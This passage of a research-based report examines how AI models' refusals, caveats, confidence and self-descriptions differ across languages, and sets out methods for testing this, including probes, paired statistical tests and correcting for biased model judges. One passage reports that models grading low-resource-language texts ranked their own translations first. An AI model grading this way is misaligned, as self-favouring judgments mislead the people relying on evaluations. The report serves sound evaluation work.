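The training also didn't guarantee that the model would explain its refusals clearly. When someone asked in Swahili how to use a gun to commit a crime, the original model replied that it had no information, then offered to explain how to use a gun. The trained model refused with "Sina uwezo wa kutoa taarifa", which literally means "I have no ability to give information". This reply is safe, but a reader could mistake the refusal for an abstention.

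### Training for the same answer in every language

Training can spread other habits besides refusal. As Huang and colleagues found, instruction tuning could raise confidence even in languages with little text.

Researchers can also train a model to agree with itself across languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, developed a method called direct consistency optimisation, which needs translated questions and candidate answers but no answer key. Its target for each answer $y$ to a question $x$ combines the original model's probabilities in two languages:

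$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)\,\rho(y'\mid x')^{\beta}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the original model, $x'$ and $y'$ are the translations, and $\beta$ sets how much the other language counts. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the first one a probability of 80% in English and 40% in Swahili. With $\beta=1$, the products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the first option and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the second. Rescaling them to add up to 100% gives the first option 73% in both languages. The language in which the model is more confident has more influence, even if the model's answer in that language is wrong.

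The formula could make a model overconfident. If the model gives one of two options 80% in both languages, the target is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. The formula counts agreement between the languages as extra evidence, although both answers come from the same model and may repeat the same mistake. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and consistency but not calibration, so their results don't show whether the trained models became overconfident.

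Training usually preserved accuracy. On a translated knowledge test, joint training in 12 languages raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by 4.0 points in English and by an average of 9.6 points in the other languages. Its consistency score, which compares how the model ranks the options in different languages, rose from 68.6 to 79.2 out of 100. Aya Expanse 8B gained only half a point of accuracy, but its consistency score rose by 5.3 points.

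Swahili was harder, because most of the models scored little better than chance in it. The researchers paired it with English and varied which language had more influence on the other.

| Setting | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy | Consistency (49.4 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | −4.8 points | +2.3 points | 59.2 |
| English has more influence | roughly unchanged | +4.2 points | 56.6 |
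| Swahili has more influence | −11.7 points | +0.2 points | 59.5 |

Of the three settings, the one that reduced English accuracy the most also had the highest consistency, so a developer who looked only at consistency would choose the worst setting.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, found an even more extreme case with a different method, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. This method raised Aya's consistency by 26.5 points but cut its accuracy by 27.2 points. The model became consistent by choosing the same option letter almost every time.

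In their comparison, direct consistency optimisation, which some of the researchers had helped to develop, gave the most dependable gains. However, the gains didn't carry over well to different tasks. Training on short factual answers barely changed results on the multiple-choice knowledge test. Training on commonsense questions with lettered options raised consistency on that test by 4 to 7 points, probably because both use option letters. Liu and colleagues saw stronger transfer, a gain of about 11 points after training on school economics alone, but they tested it on other subjects within the same multiple-choice test.

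Sometimes answers should differ between languages. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip at a restaurant, where the usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese. Consistency training didn't cause a general loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about local customs and geography. When the models had to write their own answers, accuracy in languages other than English sometimes fell, by up to 4.3 points.

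Neither study trained models on self-descriptions. The method looks well suited to "Who made you?", provided that the model gives the right name in the language where it is most confident. It would be a poor choice for "How well do you answer in this language?", because it could push the model's answer in Yoruba towards the one that is correct for English.

### How a linear probe works

The results so far concern what models write. Researchers can also check whether the information behind a refusal or an expression of doubt exists inside the model in each language. The usual tool is a probe, like those in the maths study by Zoumpoulidi and colleagues. A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum. To build one that detects faulty questions, researchers take these steps:

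1. They collect questions in one language and label each as sound or faulty.
2. They run each question through the model and record the activity at one layer, usually at the last token. The record is a list of thousands of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$.
3. They fit a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for faulty questions and low for sound ones. The probe's output is $p=\sigma(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$, where $\mathbf{v}$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant.
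4. They test the probe on new questions. To measure transfer, they keep the weights fixed and use questions in another language.

If $\mathbf{h}$ has just two numbers, say $(2,-1)$, with weights $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $b=-1$, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The function $\sigma$ turns this into 0.82, so the probe estimates an 82% chance that the question is faulty. The language model itself doesn't change.

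### Knowledge and doubt inside the model

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) built probes for eight languages, including English, Chinese, Khmer and Lao. Their main test paired questions such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" with versions that contain a false assumption, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?"

Probes transferred best between languages in the middle and upper-middle layers. In the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on English was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes trained on Khmer lost less accuracy when applied to other languages.

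Much of the loss came from a simple offset between languages. If one of the model's internal numbers averages 5 for English questions and 2 for Khmer ones, adding 3 to the Khmer number makes the averages match. Doing this for every number made the probes transfer much better, and a fuller linear conversion, fitted on translated questions, nearly eliminated the loss.

Training on translation alone also helped. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to translate questions from Khmer into English, without teaching it which ones were faulty. Probe accuracy in the best layer rose by 2.3 points on average, to 88%. Improving a model's general ability in a language can therefore make the internal signal clearer, even without training the model to admit ignorance.

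*Shared Doubt* tests whether a probe can tell that a model's answer is wrong. The researchers trained the probe on French answers from two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and tested it on five other languages. The probe learned how much weight to give each layer and relied mostly on the middle ones.

On one set of factual questions, the probe's AUROC for Qwen3 was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English. English had the lowest score of these four even though Qwen3 answered most accurately in it, so the score probably depended on how closely the model's internal representation of a language resembled that of French. A probe trained on English answers would have scored about 0.78 in English.

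Calibration carried over less well, even to Spanish. The expected calibration error was 0.12 in French, 0.20 in Spanish, 0.22 in English and 0.24 in Polish. A developer could therefore use a French probe to pick out the least reliable Spanish answers, but would need some Spanish answers already marked right or wrong before showing users the probe's percentages.

### Why a shared signal may not produce the behaviour

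Refusal shows a similar pattern. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that the languages in which a model reliably refuses share an internal signal for refusal, but that this signal is weak in some low-resource languages, such as Bashkir and Tajik.

A model can share a signal between languages and still behave very differently in them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the signal for danger averages 0.9 for harmful requests and 0.1 for harmless ones in English, but 0.55 and 0.45 in Tajik. A probe with its cut-off at 0.5 could sort many requests correctly in both languages. But if the model refuses only when the signal reaches 0.7, it will refuse most harmful requests in English and very few in Tajik.

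Even when the signal is strong enough, the model may not have learned to act on it in that language. Xiao and colleagues found some evidence of both problems. The chat version of Qwen2.5 7B correctly handled 31% of the false-assumption questions in English, 20% in Vietnamese and 8% in Khmer. A hint that the question might be faulty raised these rates to 42%, 44% and 12%. In Vietnamese, the model evidently had the information but needed a prompt to use it. In Khmer, the hint hardly helped even though a probe could detect most of the faulty questions, so the model probably also had trouble understanding the hint or writing the answer. Because the test used only faulty questions, it can't show whether the hint also made the model reject sound ones.

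This account fits the training results. English examples can strengthen a signal that other languages share, which is why they help in languages the training never included. But they can't ensure that the signal is strong enough in Slovenian or that the model knows how to refuse in it. Slovenian examples can improve both. Miao and colleagues found that after training on several languages, models used more of the shared safety pathways in the lower-resource ones than before.

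### How many developers report multilingual safety training

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined the system reports that developers had published for 24 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe answers.

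The count dates from May 2025, before the release of today's leading models, and a developer may do such training without reporting it. Newer system cards may not report it either. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Mythos Preview in seven languages, for example, shows how the model behaved in those languages but not which languages its safety training used.

Published safety research also focuses mostly on English. In the conferences and workshops that Yong and colleagues surveyed, 118 safety papers from 2024 dealt only with English, and 35 covered at least one other language. They also warn against relying on averages across languages. Vicuna, an early open-weight model, averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored only 18 in Bengali.

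## How to test whether self-descriptions match across languages and locales

A developer that adds Swahili examples to its safety training still has to check what the assistant says in Swahili. So does a clinic in Mombasa that wants to offer the assistant to patients and can't see how the developer trained it. Both can test this by asking equivalent questions in two languages, labeling the answers, and working out whether any difference comes from the language or from something else, such as a poor translation.

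### Decide what should match

Testers should list the claims they care about and choose a standard for each before seeing any answers, because it is easy to excuse an awkward difference as "cultural" afterwards.

| What the assistant says or does | Standard | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| "Anthropic made me" | Fixed fact | True in every language |
| "I am not a doctor" | Fixed fact | Appears equally often |
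| Refuses a dangerous request | Fixed fact | Refuses equally often, and answers harmless requests |
| "I answer well in Swahili" | Measured ability | Agrees with test scores in Swahili |
| "I don't know" | Measured ability | Appears when the model would be wrong |
| "I think it's every six hours" | Effect on readers | Readers rely on it to the same degree |

Some statements contain parts that need separate checks. For example, "Call 911 if she has trouble breathing" contains advice to get help, which should appear in every language, and a phone number, which should depend on the country.

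### Write the prompts

Native speakers of both languages should write the parallel prompts together and then check them by back-translation. For a Swahili prompt, a translator who hasn't seen the English original translates it back into English, and the testers compare the two English versions. Suppose the original is "my 2 yr old is burning up how much paracetamol can i give" and it comes back as "What is the recommended dose of paracetamol for a child aged two?" The second version still asks for the dose, but it no longer sounds like a worried parent, and that change of tone could change the caveats in the model's answer.

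Back-translation can also hide mistakes, because a good translator may turn a clumsy Swahili sentence into smooth English without noticing. Another native speaker should read the Swahili on its own and say whether a parent would write it.

A study of political bias used two further checks, both on translation. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 political statements, in English, Spanish and French. Before looking at any answers, they checked the official Spanish version for changes of meaning and flagged ten statements. Leaving those out didn't reverse any of the clear differences between Spanish and English. They also used DeepL, a translation program, to produce new Spanish and French versions. With these versions, 12 of the 13 clear differences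 between languages remained clear and kept the same direction.

Machine translation may be good enough for comparing models with each other. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a machine-translated test and a version corrected by people gave similar comparisons of seven models, though the machine-translated test was slightly less precise. This is less reassuring for comparing languages, because all seven models faced the same translation errors, but when testers translate English prompts into Swahili, only the Swahili prompts contain such errors. One remedy is to write half the prompts in Swahili first and translate those into English.

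Letting a model write the test is risky, especially if the same model also grades it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in low-resource languages, such as Bemba and Aymara, and grade translations of them. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. In these languages, each model reused a narrow set of phrases when writing, and about 22% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive. Each model then translated its own phrases better than the other models did.

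Parallel prompts may include translated questions that few Swahili speakers would ask. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends tests that native speakers write from scratch. This July brief from an industry body for developers of advanced models concerns help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the point applies to self-descriptions too. However, a question written only in Swahili has no English counterpart to compare it with. Testers can use parallel prompts to measure the gap and a smaller set of original Swahili questions to check that the Swahili rate is similar in realistic use.

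### Keep everything else the same

Companies can change the model behind a product name, so testers should record with each answer the exact version that the service reports, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did. The provider, settings and system prompt should be the same for both languages. Each question should start a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't affect it. Alternating between languages also helps. If testers run all the English prompts on Monday and all the Swahili ones on Friday, the effects of an update on Wednesday will look like differences between the languages.

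The answer should normally be in the language of the question. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) tested five models in English and Norwegian, varying the question and answer languages separately. The table shows the average answer length in words.

| | Answer in English | Answer in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 428 | 204 |
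| Question in Norwegian | 268 | 345 |

A tester who asked in English for a Norwegian answer would get about 200 words, while someone who asked in Norwegian would get about 345. The shorter answer has less room for caveats, so testing with English prompts could make the model look less cautious in Norwegian than it is with users who write in Norwegian.

The Frontier Model Forum advises testing the model separately from the finished product, because it is often unclear whether a failure outside English comes from the model or from the filters around it. For caveats, this means running the same prompts through both the API and the app, where a fixed notice may make up for a missing disclaimer.

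Each question needs several wordings to show how much the answers depend on phrasing, and each wording needs several runs to show how much they vary by chance. One model's list of supported languages ranged from one to 183 languages across 20 English wordings, so a single wording can be badly misleading. Repeated runs don't replace new questions, because ten runs of 20 questions produce 200 answers but still cover only 20 questions.

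### Vary the country separately

Testers can check whether a difference comes from the country by keeping the language fixed and changing only the location. They could send the same French question about a child's fever twice, with a line in the system prompt that gives the user's location as Montreal the first time and Lyon the second. The emergency number in the answer should change from 911 to 15, but the statement that the assistant isn't a doctor should stay.

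Canada also allows the reverse comparison, in which only the language changes. The tester keeps "Montreal" in the line and asks the question once in English and once in French. An assistant that gives 911 in English and 15 in French has wrongly inferred the country from the language.

The same French wording won't sound quite natural in both Montreal and Lyon, because parents there use different names for the drug. Testers can use identical wording first to isolate the effect of location, then localised wording to see the answers local users would get. They also can't learn which features a company offers in each country from a line in the system prompt. To check claims about features such as web search, they need to test the product with an account in that country.

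Telling the model about a country does not replace testing in another language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the language spread models' political scores about two and a half times as widely as assigning a different nationality did. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) also found more variation between languages than between countries named in the prompt, but it tested only eight of the 20 possible combinations of country and language, so it could not fully separate their effects. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for personal advice in 12 languages, and tentativeness was one of the qualities it measured. An English prompt that tells the model to answer as a Kenyan mother's doctor would therefore be a poor test of how it answers in Swahili.

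### Label the answers

At least two native speakers should label a random sample of answers in each language, using a written definition with examples. Raters can apply "Does the answer say that the assistant is not a medical professional?" more consistently than "Is the answer cautious?" They should not see each other's labels or a model judge's, which can sway them. A few bilingual raters should label answers in both languages to check that the two teams apply the definition the same way.

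Human labels for every answer would be best. When there are too many answers, a model judge can label them all, and people can label a sample in each language to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Compare the answers in pairs

Suppose testers ask an assistant 200 health questions in English and Swahili. A judge model checks each answer for the caveat "I am not a doctor" or an equivalent.

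| | Caveat in Swahili | No caveat in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat in English | 120 | 40 |
| No caveat in English | 10 | 30 |

The caveat appears in 160 English answers (80%) and 130 Swahili ones (65%). To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the testers can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 50 pairs that don't match. If language made no difference, about half of these would have the caveat only in English and half only in Swahili. With $b$ pairs of one kind and $c$ of the other, the statistic is

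$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-10)^2}{40+10} = 18.$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in 20 and a value of 18 or more about one time in 40,000.

The test shows that one language gets more caveats, but not how often the two languages agree on individual questions. Cohen's kappa measures that agreement. The answers match in 150 of the 200 pairs, or 75%. With rates of 80% and 65%, unrelated answers would match 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 59% of the time. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the answers achieve:

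$$\kappa = \frac{0.75-0.59}{1-0.59} \approx 0.39.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa is useful alongside McNemar's test because two languages can have the same caveat rate and still differ on many questions. Suppose that, of 200 questions asked in English and Swahili, 80 get the caveat in both languages, 40 only in English, 40 only in Swahili and 40 in neither. The rate is 60% in both languages and McNemar's statistic is zero, but 80 questions get the caveat in only one language, and kappa is just 0.17.

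Kappa is hard to interpret when a caveat is nearly universal. If 190 of 200 answer pairs include the caveat in both languages and the other ten are split evenly between English only and Swahili only, the answers match 95% of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The testers should therefore publish the number of pairs with the caveat in both languages, in English only, in Swahili only and in neither.

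Testers also need to allow for the number of comparisons. If they test ten claims in ten languages against English, about five of the 100 comparisons will pass the one-in-20 threshold by chance, even if language makes no difference. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) used an exact version of McNemar's test on about 500 pairs at a time and adjusted the results for all 408 main comparisons together.

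### Check the judge in each language

The 15-point gap could also come from the judge. Model judges often treat languages differently, as they did in the Singapore-led refusal tests and in the guardrail scores for answers to refugees' questions. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Average scores differed between languages by up to about half a point on a five-point scale, and lower-resource languages tended to get higher scores. With the same pass mark for both languages, one judge accepted 23% of the English answers in a safety test and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

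The usual check on a judge can miss this problem because it tests whether the judge picks the better of two answers in the same language, which doesn't depend on how generous its scores are overall. The judges were often more than 90% accurate on this check. Adjusting separately for each language removed about 61% of the differences in acceptance rates. The rest remained partly because the bias also varied from one answer to another.

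Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fairness or Fluency?* that other studies found lower scores for low-resource languages. Testers therefore can't assume either that a judge is too generous in Swahili or that it is too harsh. *Fairness or Fluency?* asked seven models, including GPT-5.1, to choose between a right and a wrong answer in 15 languages. The models did worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and one of the Qwen3 models were close to guessing. When the question and only one of the answers were in English, most models favoured the English answer. A judge should therefore see the English and Swahili answers separately. If it had to choose the more careful of the two, it might pick the English one because of the language.

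Judges can also contradict themselves between languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on the same material in up to 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3, with less agreement in low-resource languages. Some of the low scores arise because the judges saw only correct answers, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all labels are the same. GPT-3.5, for example, accepted 97.7% of the answers on one reading test but had a kappa of only 0.14. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades made them more consistent, and a majority vote of three open-weight models was usually more consistent than the worst of the three. The judges were all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

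Researchers often fail to check model judges against reliable labels in the languages where they most need to. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other reliable labels in at least one language. But one team used its judge in five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no such comparison, and three of those judged text in low-resource languages.

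Testers should repeat the human check whenever they change the judge or its instructions, because the earlier check may not apply to the new setup. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared nine ways of instructing four judges in 27 languages and found that the best instructions for one judge may not suit another.

### Correct for the judge's mistakes

Human labels also make it possible to correct the rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

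$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers in which the judge found a caveat. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of real caveats it finds, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of answers without a caveat that it labels correctly.

Suppose native speakers check the invented example and find that the judge detects 95% of English caveats but only 80% of Swahili ones, with no false positives in either language. Then $q_0$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $p/q_1$.

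| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Rate according to the judge | 80% | 65% |
| Share of real caveats the judge finds | 95% | 80% |
| Corrected rate | 84% | 81% |

Correcting for the judge's errors shrinks the gap from 15 points to about 3, so most of the gap came from those errors. If the judge's misses in one language are unrelated to its misses in the other, about 158 questions actually got the caveat in both languages. In about 30 of these, the judge found the English caveat but missed the Swahili one, and they make up most of the 40 pairs that seemed to have the caveat only in English. Kappa rises from 0.39 to about 0.74 after the correction.

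Native speakers could find most of these errors quickly. This judge never reports a caveat that isn't there, so they could skip the 120 pairs in which it found a caveat in both languages. In the other 80 pairs, they would have to read only the answers in which the judge found no caveat.

The correction needs a separate sensitivity for each language. If the testers used the English figure of 95% for both, the corrected rates would be 84% and 68%, and the gap would grow to 16 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more serious error in a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions, where correcting both with the same error rates made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between languages.

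Corrected rates are also less precise than they look. Suppose the 80% figure for Swahili comes from 50 answers that people labelled as having a caveat, of which the judge found 40. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the corrected Swahili rate is 81%, give or take about 14 points. The testers could say that the judge's errors might explain the original gap, but not that the two languages have the same rate. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, it takes about 200 human labels to narrow the whole range to ten points, even with unlimited judged answers.

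No correction works when the judge can barely tell answers with caveats from those without. The denominator $q_0+q_1-1$ is then close to zero, so a small error in $q_0$ or $q_1$ greatly changes the result. The formula also fails when a judge finds no caveats. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of errors by AI agents that handle transactions, points out that a reported rate of 0% sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people check some of the cases. If a judge reports no caveats in 200 Yoruba answers, the model may have written none, or the judge may not recognise them in Yoruba.

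### Compare the gap with the effect of rewording

Even with perfect labels, a difference between the answers to a prompt and its translation may have little to do with language. Translating a question also rewords it, and rewording a question in English can change the answer too. Only the part of the difference that exceeds this normal variation is evidence that language affects the answers.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested the effect of wording by using DeepL to translate all three language versions of their questionnaire into German and back. With the official wording, GPT-3.5's economic score was 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English. After the rewording, the difference was practically zero. The difference between French and English fell from 4.8 points to 2.6 but remained clear. In English, four of the five models scored between 0.9 and 2.5 points further right on the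 economic scale with the new wording, so rewording could shift a score by as much as the original gap between Spanish and English. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, which may have caused some of the change.

The invented caveat test can show how to make the comparison. Suppose this time that people labelled every answer and confirmed the rates of 80% and 65%. Native speakers then write four more wordings of each question in their own language, which gives these caveat rates for the five versions:

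| | Lowest | | | | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 74% | 80% | 86% | 90% | 80% |
| Swahili | 52% | 60% | 65% | 71% | 77% | 65% |

With only one wording in each language, the testers could have found anything from an English lead of 38 points to a Swahili lead of 7. The averages are more reliable. To see whether a 15-point gap between them is unusual, the testers can divide the ten rates into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways. Ten of these divisions, about 4%, give a gap of at least 15 points in either direction, so language probably does make a difference here. A gap of three points, like the one left after correcting the judge, would be hard to detect with this much variation between wordings.

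*Clash of Languages* (2026) used the same shuffling method on real data to study how the prompting language affects the political neutrality of 11 models. It compared each model's pattern across languages with the average of the other ten, then shuffled the language labels 500 times. All 11 models matched the others better than the shuffled labels would predict, which is good evidence of a shared effect of language. But even in averages of ten passages for each language and topic, sampling noise made up 8.8% of all the variation, about the same as the effects of language.

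### Act on the result

If a model gets a fixed fact wrong in one language, the quickest fix is usually to state the fact in the system prompt, since models without one tend to guess. The testers should then rerun the prompts in every language, including those that passed, because the new instruction could cause mistakes elsewhere. If a disclaimer is missing in Swahili, the developer should add it through the system prompt or show a permanent notice in the app. Removing the English disclaimer to make the rates match would leave English speakers worse off without helping anyone who writes in Swahili.

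If the assistant is much weaker in a language than it claims, it should warn users in that language and tell them what to do next. For example, it could tell a mother in Mombasa, in Swahili, "I make more mistakes about medicines in Swahili than in English, so please check the dose with a pharmacist." The warning should not appear in languages where the assistant does well, because readers would learn to ignore it.

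Differences in style can usually stay. If Japanese answers contain more hedges than English ones but readers check both equally often, the developer doesn't need to change them. If readers check the Japanese answers less often, the developer should reword them and repeat the experiment with readers.

Sometimes the test uncovers inconsistency within a single language. For example, an assistant might give a caveat to 90% of people who phrase a question one way in English and 70% of those who phrase it another way. Fixing that will probably help more users than closing a three-point gap between English and Swahili. If the human-labeled sample is too small to settle the matter, the next step is to label more answers before changing the assistant.

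The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately for each language, and for each dialect or script where relevant, along with how often raters disagreed. It also advises keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly, because published questions can end up in training data, sometimes in translation. Its brief describes emerging practice and doesn't test whether these steps make results more accurate. However, the judge studies support the brief's advice to validate a judge separately in each language.

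A result also applies only to the version tested, because an upgrade can reverse the direction of a difference between languages. On the official questionnaire that Levy Yeyati and colleagues used, GPT-3.5's economic score was 4.8 points further right in French than in English, while GPT-4o's was 0.9 points further left in French.
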